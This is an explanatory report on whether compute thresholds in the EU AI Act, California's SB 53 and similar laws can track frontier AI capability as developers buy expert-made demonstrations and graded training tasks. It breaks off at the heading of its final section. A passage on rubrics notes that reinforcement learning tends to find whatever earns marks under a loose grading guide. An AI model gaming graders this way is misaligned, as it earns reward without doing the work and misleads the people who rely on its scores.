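# Human-made training data and the limits of compute thresholds for frontier AI

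## How human-made data and computing power enter a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its main inputs are data and computation, and lawmakers have mostly used computation to decide which models regulators should watch. They usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets one at 10^25 operations.

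Developers also spend heavily on data. For years most of it was text that anyone could copy from the internet. Now they also pay for training material produced by lawyers, doctors, programmers and other specialists. Companies called data vendors recruit people to make this material and sell it to AI developers. One vendor, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Human-made data means all training material whose content people wrote, demonstrated, designed or graded, including old web pages. A count of operations doesn't measure the quality of that material, because a computer performs as many operations on a thousand words of spam as on a thousand words of expert legal advice.

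### Counting the computation

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and a program that uses them to predict text. To train it, a computer feeds it text, measures how wrong its predictions are and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations that a computer must perform to train the model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard approximation:

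training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and T is the number of tokens it processes in training. Two of the six operations compute the prediction, and four compute the correction.

Instella-MoE, a small model with openly released weights, uses about 3 billion parameters per token. The main part of its training covered 7.1 trillion tokens, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). These figures imply roughly 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eightieth of the European threshold. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip at its full rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The run would therefore need about 670 such chips for a week, and more in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

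### Pre-training on text

Training begins with pre-training. The model receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next token, the computer corrects the parameters, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. People wrote the text, nearly all of them for some other purpose, and the developer's staff decide what to collect and discard. The rest is computation, and pre-training has historically taken by far the largest share of the computation used in training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text in Claude Opus 5's training corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens.

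Many developers add a shorter stage, called mid-training, that uses selected material. Instella's mid-training data was weighted toward science, mathematics and reasoning and totaled about 100 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of the pre-training amount.

A model that has only been pre-trained can continue a document, but it has had little training in following a user's instructions. Given the facts of a contract dispute, it may simply add more facts.

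### Supervised training on demonstrations

Suppose a data vendor hires a contract lawyer. She invents a client, a manufacturer that wants to drop a supplier over late deliveries. She also invents their contract, which lets the manufacturer terminate only after it has given written notice and the supplier has had thirty days to fix the problem. Then she writes the memo a good associate would write, advising the client that it cannot terminate yet and should serve notice today.

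The request and the memo together make a demonstration, a worked example by a person for a model to imitate. Training on it works much like pre-training. The model predicts each token of the memo from the request and the tokens before it, and each correction makes the model slightly more likely to write something similar when given a similar request.

People supply nearly everything of value at this stage, which requires little computing. If the memo is 3,000 tokens long and the model trains on it twice, it adds 6,000 tokens to T. A hundred thousand such memos would take an enormous amount of legal work but add only 600 million tokens, less than a hundredth of one percent of Instella's 7.1 trillion. Heim and Koessler (2024) found that fine-tuning (further training of a pre-trained model) usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and up to about 14 percent in the largest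 case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model.

The memo gives the model one good answer to imitate but doesn't show which features made it good, so the model may learn the lawyer's layout as readily as her reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning on graded tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for its own attempts rather than example answers. Each training task is a problem with a grading method, and the model attempts it many times in a training environment, which simulates software or a workplace. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give examples such as a code repository with a bug to fix, or a copy of Excel with a raw dataset and a request for a table of revenue by region. The grader scores each attempt, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make the behavior in the better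 attempts more likely.

Code comes with a convenient grader, since its tests either pass or fail. A legal memo has none, so the lawyer has to write one. Her scoring guide (the trade calls it a rubric) is a list of statements, each true or false of any given answer and each with a weight. For the law and finance questions that Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, collected at the data vendor Scale AI, professionals wrote between 10 and 30 such statements per question, with weights from −10 to +10. On that pattern a very short guide for the supplier dispute might look like this, with the marks for four attempts by the model:

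| Statement about the memo | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the client must first give written notice | +8 | true | true | true | true |
| Says that the supplier then has thirty days to put things right | +8 | true | false | false | false |
| Recommends serving notice now | +4 | true | true | false | false |
| Advises that the client may terminate at once | −10 | false | false | true | false |
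| Score out of 20, with a floor at zero | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

Another AI model marks each statement true or false, and the resulting score becomes the reward. The average reward here is 0.5, so the computer adjusts the parameters to make attempts like A and B more likely and attempts like C and D less likely, with the strongest adjustments for A and C. If all four attempts had scored the same, comparing them would not have shown which kinds to make more likely. Buyers therefore want tasks that the model passes some of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

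A loose grading guide does damage because reinforcement learning tends to find whatever earns marks, whether or not the work deserves them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor Surge AI tries to prevent this. An expert writes a reference answer, then writes the guide's statements against it, and a second expert reviews both. The first expert also grades the reference answer by hand and checks that the AI judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One statement that told a poet to avoid alliteration failed because the judge treated "his heart" as alliteration. Even careful guides leave some noise in the grades. Akyürek and colleagues found that their better AI judges agreed with experts about as often as two experts agreed with each other, which was only moderately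 often.

The lawyer's memo can therefore serve both as a demonstration and as the reference answer from which she writes the guide. Mercor's *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)*, a standing advertisement for lawyers, likewise describes both a motion or brief drafted from a set of facts and the reference answer for grading a model's attempt.

Richer environments take more people to build. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes environments built by teams of lawyers, bankers and consultants, who took roles such as partner and associate and worked through an invented project for five to ten days. Their emails, spreadsheets and drafts, about 166 files per project, became the workplace in which a model must find the information each task requires. Mercor built these environments as a published test of AI models, not for training. However, training environments have the same parts,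 and Barber and Denain report that developers use such environments for both purposes.

The lawyer's work requires far more computation when used as a training task than as a demonstration. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter for each token that a model generates and 6 for each token it trains on, so each token of an attempt, which is both generated and trained on, takes 8. Sixty-four attempts as long as the memo therefore take about 85 times the compute of one pass over the memo itself, not counting the long reasoning that current models write out first. Buying more demonstrations barely changes a developer's total compute, but using more training tasks requires much more. Barber and Denain also argue that without varied, well-made tasks, much of any extra compute for reinforcement learning risks being wasted.

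Training also combines human and machine work. Developers train on a model's successful attempts at a task as if they were demonstrations. In the experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), AI models wrote the scoring guides from reference answers already in the datasets.

### Five kinds of human-made data

In arguments about thresholds, "data" can mean any of five things. They differ in whether the material is novel (not already on the public internet) and whether it is proprietary (held by a developer or its supplier and not freely available to others).

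| Kind | Example | Novel? | Proprietary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Court judgments and legal blogs on the web | No | No |
| Licensed archives | A legal publisher's back catalogue | Partly | Yes |
| Commissioned demonstrations | The lawyer's memo | Yes | Yes |
| Training tasks with graders or scoring guides | The supplier dispute and its guide | Mostly | Mostly |
| Records of product use | A chat in which a user corrects a draft contract | Yes | Yes |

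Public text is abundant but finite. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue estimates the useful stock at about 300 trillion tokens. He adds that much working knowledge was never published and exists only inside organizations or in people's heads. Commissioned work is one way to obtain the knowledge in people's heads. Mercor tells its lawyers that the work will involve no confidential material from any employer or client, so a memo like the one above adds the lawyer's judgment, applied to invented facts.

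Some cases do not fit neatly into the table. Part of a licensed archive may already be on the open web, in which case the developer is paying more for permission than for information. Many early training tasks came from mathematics problems and program code that were free online. Vendors publish some of their tasks and guides and sell others to several developers at once, so proprietary data need not be exclusive to one model. Anthropic lists physical texts among its sources for Claude Opus 5, and a printed book can be novel in this sense even though any rival could buy a copy.

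A single developer may use most of these kinds of data. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the training data for its Claude 4 models included public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from data-labeling services and paid contractors, and data from users who had opted in.

### What it means to track capability

If a regulator ignores inputs and tests only finished models, the developer will already hold any dangerous capability the tests reveal, in a form that someone could steal. Thorough tests are also too expensive to run on every model. Early signs that a model may be dangerous let a regulator pick out a few models in advance, so that their developers can secure their systems during training and prepare the tests.

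Heim and Koessler argue that training compute suits this purpose better than the alternatives. Developers can estimate it before training from the model's design and the amount of data, and the companies that rent out the chips can verify it without seeing the data. It also rises with cost, which keeps small firms out of scope. However, its link to risk is indirect. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but there are exceptions at every step. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk but still recommends it as an initial filter, followed by closer examination.

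An input tracks capability only if models above the threshold are reliably more capable than models below it. If a model above the threshold turns out to be unremarkable, its developer does some extra paperwork and the regulator loses some time. Missing a model below the threshold that matches the best ones above it is a worse error for a filter, because nobody then takes the closer look that would have caught it.

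The question is therefore whether training compute would still serve as an advance sign if progress came to depend on novel human-made data. Heim and Koessler considered a similar possibility in 2024. They wrote that pre-training might become less crucial to a model's final capabilities, which would make compute a less precise proxy. They expected any such change to be gradual.

Even if the condition holds, a compute threshold can still track capability, because tracking requires only that compute and capability rise together, whatever the cause. If the developers with the best legal memos and training tasks also have the most chips, the threshold will still cover the right models, even where the memos are responsible for the latest gains. It stops working once a developer can stay below the threshold and make up the difference with better data.

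## What compute thresholds count and what they leave out

A developer has to estimate a model's total compute to know whether it will cross a threshold, and each law defines that total slightly differently. European regulators can still apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, while California's law excludes such a model regardless of its capabilities.

### The European Union

The AI Act gives the developer of every general-purpose model some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced ones, must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

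In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, which enforces these duties, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Instella-MoE, at roughly 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, would just qualify. The threshold is only indicative, and a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP.

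The Act's systemic-risk rules formally apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. A developer should estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. If the first estimate is below that threshold, the developer has to keep counting, because later training adds to the total.

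A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission advises the developer to support this argument with benchmark results or forecasts and with other details, including how it curated and processed its data. Data quality can therefore help a developer exempt a model from the stricter rules, but it does not affect whether the model is presumed to fall under them.

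Training data does play a part in the Act's other route, which lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria. As reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the list begins with the number of parameters, followed by "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens", then training compute and the types of input and output. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

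In principle, the Commission could cite a large purchase of excellent legal memos as one reason to designate a model. However, the only measure of data that the annex suggests is the token count, which measures size but not quality. The Commission also has to learn about the model first, and for now only compute triggers a developer's duty to notify it. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have no such duty, even if the model were as capable as any on the market and so met the legal definition of high-impact capabilities.

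These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline puts the start of enforcement at August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, still gives it as 10^25.

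Most of the pressure has been to raise that figure. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold outdated in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but gave work on the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

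The main complaint about the threshold is that it will soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of public models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, with a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028. They also found that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A higher or moving threshold would shorten the list, but either would miss a model that had caught up with larger ones through better data, and raising the threshold would leave more room below it for such a model.

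### The United States and South Korea

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first American compute threshold. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This set a precedent for varying a compute threshold by the type of training data. The order considered only the subject of the data, so a poor collection of sequences counted the same as a good one.

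President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order still showed that governments can administer reporting rules based on compute.

*SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, must publish a short report with each new release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework and sending the state summaries of certain risk assessments, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

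The revenue test applies in addition to the compute test. A company with $10 billion in revenue but no model above 10^26 operations has no duties under these provisions, however much it spends on expert data.

Amendments narrowed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They raised the revenue figure from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed a provision letting the attorney general make adjustments by regulation. California therefore has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only recommend changes. The legislature accepts in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need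 further legislation.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset estimated to exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Its middle projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 across its slower and faster scenarios.

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 combined that figure with a test of spending on compute. Under that bill, a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, would also have counted as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect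 on January 1, 2027.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026. Its enforcement decree sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute for the act's safety duties, along with conditions on how advanced a system is and how seriously it could affect people. The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments that apply to the companies that signed it.

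### Which operations go into the total

The European instructions are the most detailed. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data with AI models. If a model writes 100 practice answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the developer counts the compute for all 100. By the same logic, the developer should count every attempt in reinforcement learning, including failed ones.

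Some of the exclusions fit awkwardly with that general rule. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, but the developer need not count the compute used to train the teacher. The developer can also leave out the compute used to train a reward model, which scores attempts during reinforcement learning. Both contribute to the finished model's capabilities. The Commission also excludes experiments that improve a model only through what staff learned from them.

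Under SB 53, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

| Input | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private machine-made data | Counted, with discarded samples | Not mentioned |
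| Generating machine-made data that is public | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Work by human experts | No operations to count | No operations to count |

The Commission lets developers choose how to estimate the total. They can use the formula from the previous section, 6 × parameters × tokens, or they can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At half the chips' top speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

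Regulators mostly have to trust the compute figures that developers report. Ansari found that the European and American rules relied on these figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

In 2025 writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI argued that the gaps in these counts were growing more serious. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, so a rule that counted pre-training missed little. Developers have since come to rely more on other methods, several of which the rules wholly or partly miss:

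- **Distillation.** DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters. Training it took about 3 percent of the compute that had gone into the teacher.
- **Machine-made data.** Generating it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for a model called phi-4, which is an unusually high share. The AI Act counts this compute, but Executive Order 14110 did not. For the Kimi K2 model, the developer had other models generate whole training environments, with tasks and scoring guides, and current rules do not neatly capture the compute behind those.
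- **Reward models.** A developer may generate millions of answers to build one.
- **Tools.** Code execution and web search make a model more capable after training, at no cost in training compute.

The same writers object to adding up compute across the stages of training as if an operation were worth the same in each. They estimate that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, the model they think o1 was built on. Yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent, partly because o1 also reasoned for longer before answering. They still consider compute thresholds useful for choosing which models to examine, and they expect the developers that spend the most on compute to keep producing the most capable models.

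Most of these omissions involve computation. A legislature could add the teacher model's computation to the total, as New York's original bill partly did by covering distilled models, or give more weight to reinforcement learning. Such corrections would not count the contract lawyer's day of work on her memo and scoring guide, because her work involves no training operations. It affects the total only through the tokens the model later reads or generates.

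### Two purchases of expert work

In an example with invented figures, a developer pre-trains a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, this takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the European threshold. The developer then considers two purchases from a data vendor. Each would consist of 100,000 items at $1,000 an item, for a total of $100 million per purchase.

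The first purchase is a set of demonstrations of 10,000 tokens each, and the model trains on each of them once. The second is a set of training tasks. The model attempts each task 64 times, and each attempt runs to 500,000 tokens, as it might for a long project in a simulated office. Each token of an attempt again takes 8 operations per parameter, counting both generation and training.

| Purchase | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | Compute added (FLOP) | New total (FLOP) |
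|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 demonstrations | 1 billion | 6 | 6 × 10^20 | 9.0006 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 training tasks | 3.2 trillion | 8 | about 2.6 × 10^24 | about 1.16 × 10^25 |

The demonstrations add less than 0.01 percent to the model's total training compute. The tasks cost the same but add more than 4,000 times as much compute, which brings the total above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. About 39,000 tasks, costing $39 million, would have been enough to exceed it. Exceeding it with demonstrations alone would take about 167 million of them, at a cost of $167 billion.

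Demonstrations therefore add almost nothing to the compute counted toward a threshold, while reinforcement-learning tasks can add a lot. That increase comes from the model making many long attempts, regardless of the tasks' quality. If the attempts in this example were 50,000 tokens long instead of 500,000, the same 100,000 tasks would leave the model below the threshold, at about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

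The Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate to within 30 percent. For a reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that allows an error of 2.7 × 10^24, slightly more than all the compute the tasks add. The margin is for honest uncertainty, so a developer could not use it to leave out a known stage of training. Still, a total this close to the threshold could fall on either side of it.

A company that trains someone else's model can add more compute before it reaches a threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it takes on the duties of a model provider only if its changes use more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For the model in this example, the limit would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A legal software company could make both purchases, spend $200 million on expert work, train its own copy of the model on all of it and stay under that limit.

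## The case that human-made data is the input the rules miss

The legal software company in the last example could buy a great deal of expert work and stay under the compute threshold. Critics of such thresholds can generalize from cases like this. Useful public text is running out, and models are weak at work that nobody has published. Developers therefore buy new data, and their models increasingly differ according to what each one bought. These purchases add little to a count of operations, so a threshold will rank models wrongly and miss some that matter.

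The steps in this argument come from different writers. In *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), DePue argues for the first half of it and does not discuss thresholds. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang ask organizations that track the inputs to AI to also track the cost of human data. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) call data a neglected tool for governing frontier models, though they would use it alongside compute rules.

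### Public text is running out

DePue describes the internet as a one-time subsidy to AI. He writes that models improve as developers increase model size and training data in proportion. By the formula given earlier, ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens take a hundred times the compute. Developers have kept getting enough chips for this, but they have no second internet to draw data from. He adds that they are also running short of hard mathematics and coding problems for reinforcement learning.

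His figure of 300 trillion useful tokens matches the estimate by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) in *Will we run out of data?* They forecast that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they trained models on far more text than the models' size required. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for the estimate is wide, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

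The shortage also sets in far above the legal thresholds. If the previous section's hypothetical model had twenty times the parameters and twenty times the text, it would use all 300 trillion tokens and take 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP to train, 360 times the European threshold and 36 times the Californian one. A developer working just below 10^25 FLOP still has plenty of free text. The shortage gives the largest developers a reason to buy data, but it does not by itself help smaller ones catch up.

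### Much skilled work left no public record

DePue observes that where models underperform, the relevant data is almost always private, expensive, undigitized or nonexistent. He thinks models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if developers had as much training material for those tasks as they have for code. He calls data coverage "the binding constraint" on automating the economy.

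Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most tasks the web holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Code is the exception, because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. Learning other jobs from the web is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labor to bring models to their present level at programming, and says that most other tasks are in that position now. He also quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang, who recalls that each increase in scale used to bring a bundle of new capabilities, whereas "now we put in the work to unlock each one".

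Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer may lack quantity (more memos like the ones it has), quality (better memos of the same sort) or coverage (any record of how a lawyer gets from a client's emails to a memo). DePue and Reed are mostly concerned with coverage.

The comparison with code is weaker evidence than it looks. Law lacks both the automatic graders and the public examples that code has, so the gap between the two fields cannot show how much each factor contributes. Forethought also expects the constraint to loosen. It argues that once AI systems can do AI research, they could design a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, and developers could gather those examples in a few months. DePue and Reed both reply that efficient learning does not help where the data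 does not exist.

Reed, who warns that his claims are "bombastic", also disagrees with DePue about the remedy. He thinks the most valuable data is created only when AI systems work for real customers, who then accept or reject the results. If so, a vendor's lawyers working for invented clients can supply only part of the missing data, and companies with widely used products have an advantage over companies with large data budgets.

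### Developers buy what the web lacks

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write in *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) that developers are exhausting public data and turning to proprietary sources, in deals that reach hundreds of millions of dollars. DePue expects this to make their models less alike. He argues that frontier models have felt similar because they learned from much the same internet, and that exclusive collections will make data "a major moat". He attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity largely to focused work on data, including custom tasks and environments.

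Some test results fit this account. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. But developers also differ in their training methods and in how they divide compute between subjects, and either difference could produce the same pattern.

Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training, which is all training after pre-training. They believe that OpenAI spends more on data than its rivals, and say that it bought hundreds of copies of websites, often at about $20,000 each, to train models to use a browser. Their account shows that a developer can improve a model greatly without a larger pre-training run. But they credit OpenAI's progress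 to both data and a large increase in compute for reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the purchases.

Not every purchase sets a developer apart. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive environments and tasks cost four to five times as much as those a vendor may sell to several developers, so buyers have a strong reason to share. Rivals can also copy data indirectly, by training on a model's outputs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that this is why openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that outputs contain much of what a model learned from its data but reveal little about its developer's training tricks, so fast imitation suggests that data is "the real driver of progress". DePue agrees that data matters most, but an advantage that rivals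 can copy in four months does little to protect a developer from competition.

### The purchases hardly register in a FLOP count

The rules miss demonstrations, as the earlier example showed, but training tasks do add to the compute they count. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced a task at $200 to $2,000, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning. At those prices, a developer pays more to use a task than to buy it. The estimate comes from Mechanize, which sells tasks and benefits if buyers worry about wasting compute on cheap ones, but even at half that amount, large purchases of tasks would noticeably raise the total.

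Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that post-training compute was still only about 5 percent of pre-training compute for the Chinese developer Qwen, and probably less than that for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. As developers expand reinforcement learning, more of their use of human-made tasks will show up in the compute count.

Zhu and Kang's cost comparison needs a similar qualification. They compare the price of human data with the cost of compute for final training runs, excluding experiments and data center construction. Thresholds exclude those too, so the comparison is more useful for discussing thresholds than company budgets.

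### Does a threshold then miss the models that matter?

To make this case, critics need an example of a model that a compute threshold misclassifies because of its data. The best-known example of a newer model outperforming one with a larger final training run is OpenAI's GPT-5, which is better than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* attributes GPT-5's smaller run to OpenAI's focus on post-training and predicts a return to larger runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

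Ranking the models by compute put both pairs in the wrong order. But a threshold only divides models into two groups, so a wrong order matters only when the threshold falls between the two models. These cases also do not isolate the effect of human-made data, because GPT-5's strength came partly from compute used for reinforcement learning.

Smaller companies fit the argument better. Kourabi and Patel say that Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, can post-train competitive models on their users' data without the resources of a large developer. Like the legal software company, a firm that does this to someone else's model can stay below the European one-third limit. Specialized models may be another gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that systems trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous capabilities in particular areas even if they score poorly on general tests.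 Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for biological models to address that problem.

A threshold could also fail for reasons unrelated to human-made data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against relying on training compute alone, partly because better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires and partly because developers now use more compute when a model answers a question. A capable model below the threshold may therefore owe its capability to something other than human-made data.

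The larger problem for the argument is that the companies that buy the most data are, at present, largely the ones that use the most compute, so compute still identifies the right models. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) reports rough industry estimates of more than $10 billion in data spending that year, the vast majority of it by about five companies. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* says the company's customers include the "top 5 AI labs" but does not name them.

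DePue's own forecast also implies that the developers with the largest data budgets will be those with the largest compute budgets. He estimates that developers now spend roughly $7 billion a year with vendors, not counting their internal work, and expects the total to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require it to nearly double every year. He argues that developers will spend a significant fraction of their compute budgets on data because the two are equally important. Compute spending is still much larger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than DePue's estimate for all vendors in a year.

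The overlap may not last. Mercor earned about 91 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from developers of foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The company forecasts that their share will fall below a third by 2030 as it sells more to start-ups and large firms in other industries. It had a reason to predict a broader market, because it was seeking investors, who worry about its dependence on a few customers. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company also hopes to win more Chinese developers as clients.

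Thresholds apply to individual models rather than companies, and the five or so large buyers can train models of any size. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer with enormous computing resources could put its best data, and everything it learned from its experiments, into a model whose training compute stays below the threshold. Regulators could overlook that model, even though the overlap makes them unlikely to overlook the company.

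### Scarce, decisive and invisible

People who make this argument tend to conflate three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that data is scarce, that it is decisive and that regulators cannot see it.

Data is scarce only if developers willing to pay cannot get enough, even after reusing what they have, generating more with AI models and improving how efficiently models learn. High prices and a finite supply of free text do not prove this. Barber and Denain's interviews suggest a narrower shortage. One founder told them that finding experts is not that hard, but that managing them and controlling quality is. Sellers have an obvious interest in the broader claim that data itself is scarce. Mercor tells customers on its website that when models reach their limits, "progress depends on data quality". DePue's essay also partly argues for data companies as a business. He calls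 them an excellent bet, reasoning that by the time developers no longer need data, "it's probably over for everything else too".

To show that data is decisive, a researcher would train two models with the same compute and methods, give only one of them the purchased data, and test both on work that the data was not designed for. For a compute threshold to fail, the gain would also have to be large enough to bring a model trained with less compute than the threshold up to frontier performance. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small-scale experiment of roughly this form, in which better data contributed more than better model designs, but the data was public text and included no commissioned expert work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most gains usually credited to algorithms might be due to better data. Better data need not be scarce.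 A developer with an excellent filter for free web pages could get more from the same compute without paying any experts, and neither a FLOP count nor a record of spending on human data would show the improvement.

The weak form of the claim about regulators is that current thresholds do not count the quality of data, which is true. The strong form is that regulators could not observe data even if they tried. Hausenloy and colleagues give some support for the strong form by pointing out that people can copy data at almost no cost and carry it on a hard drive, while large-scale computing needs buildings full of specialized hardware. But commissioning data leaves invoices, contracts and payroll records. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas documented training-data deals from 2020 to 2025, and Zhu and Kang, who propose tracking costs, assume that someone can obtain the figures. Those records would show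 a regulator how much a developer had spent on legal memos, for example. To prove the strong form, a critic would have to show that even a regulator who could also read the memos and test models trained with and without them could not tell whether the memos had made the model more capable.

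## The case that computing power still identifies the frontier

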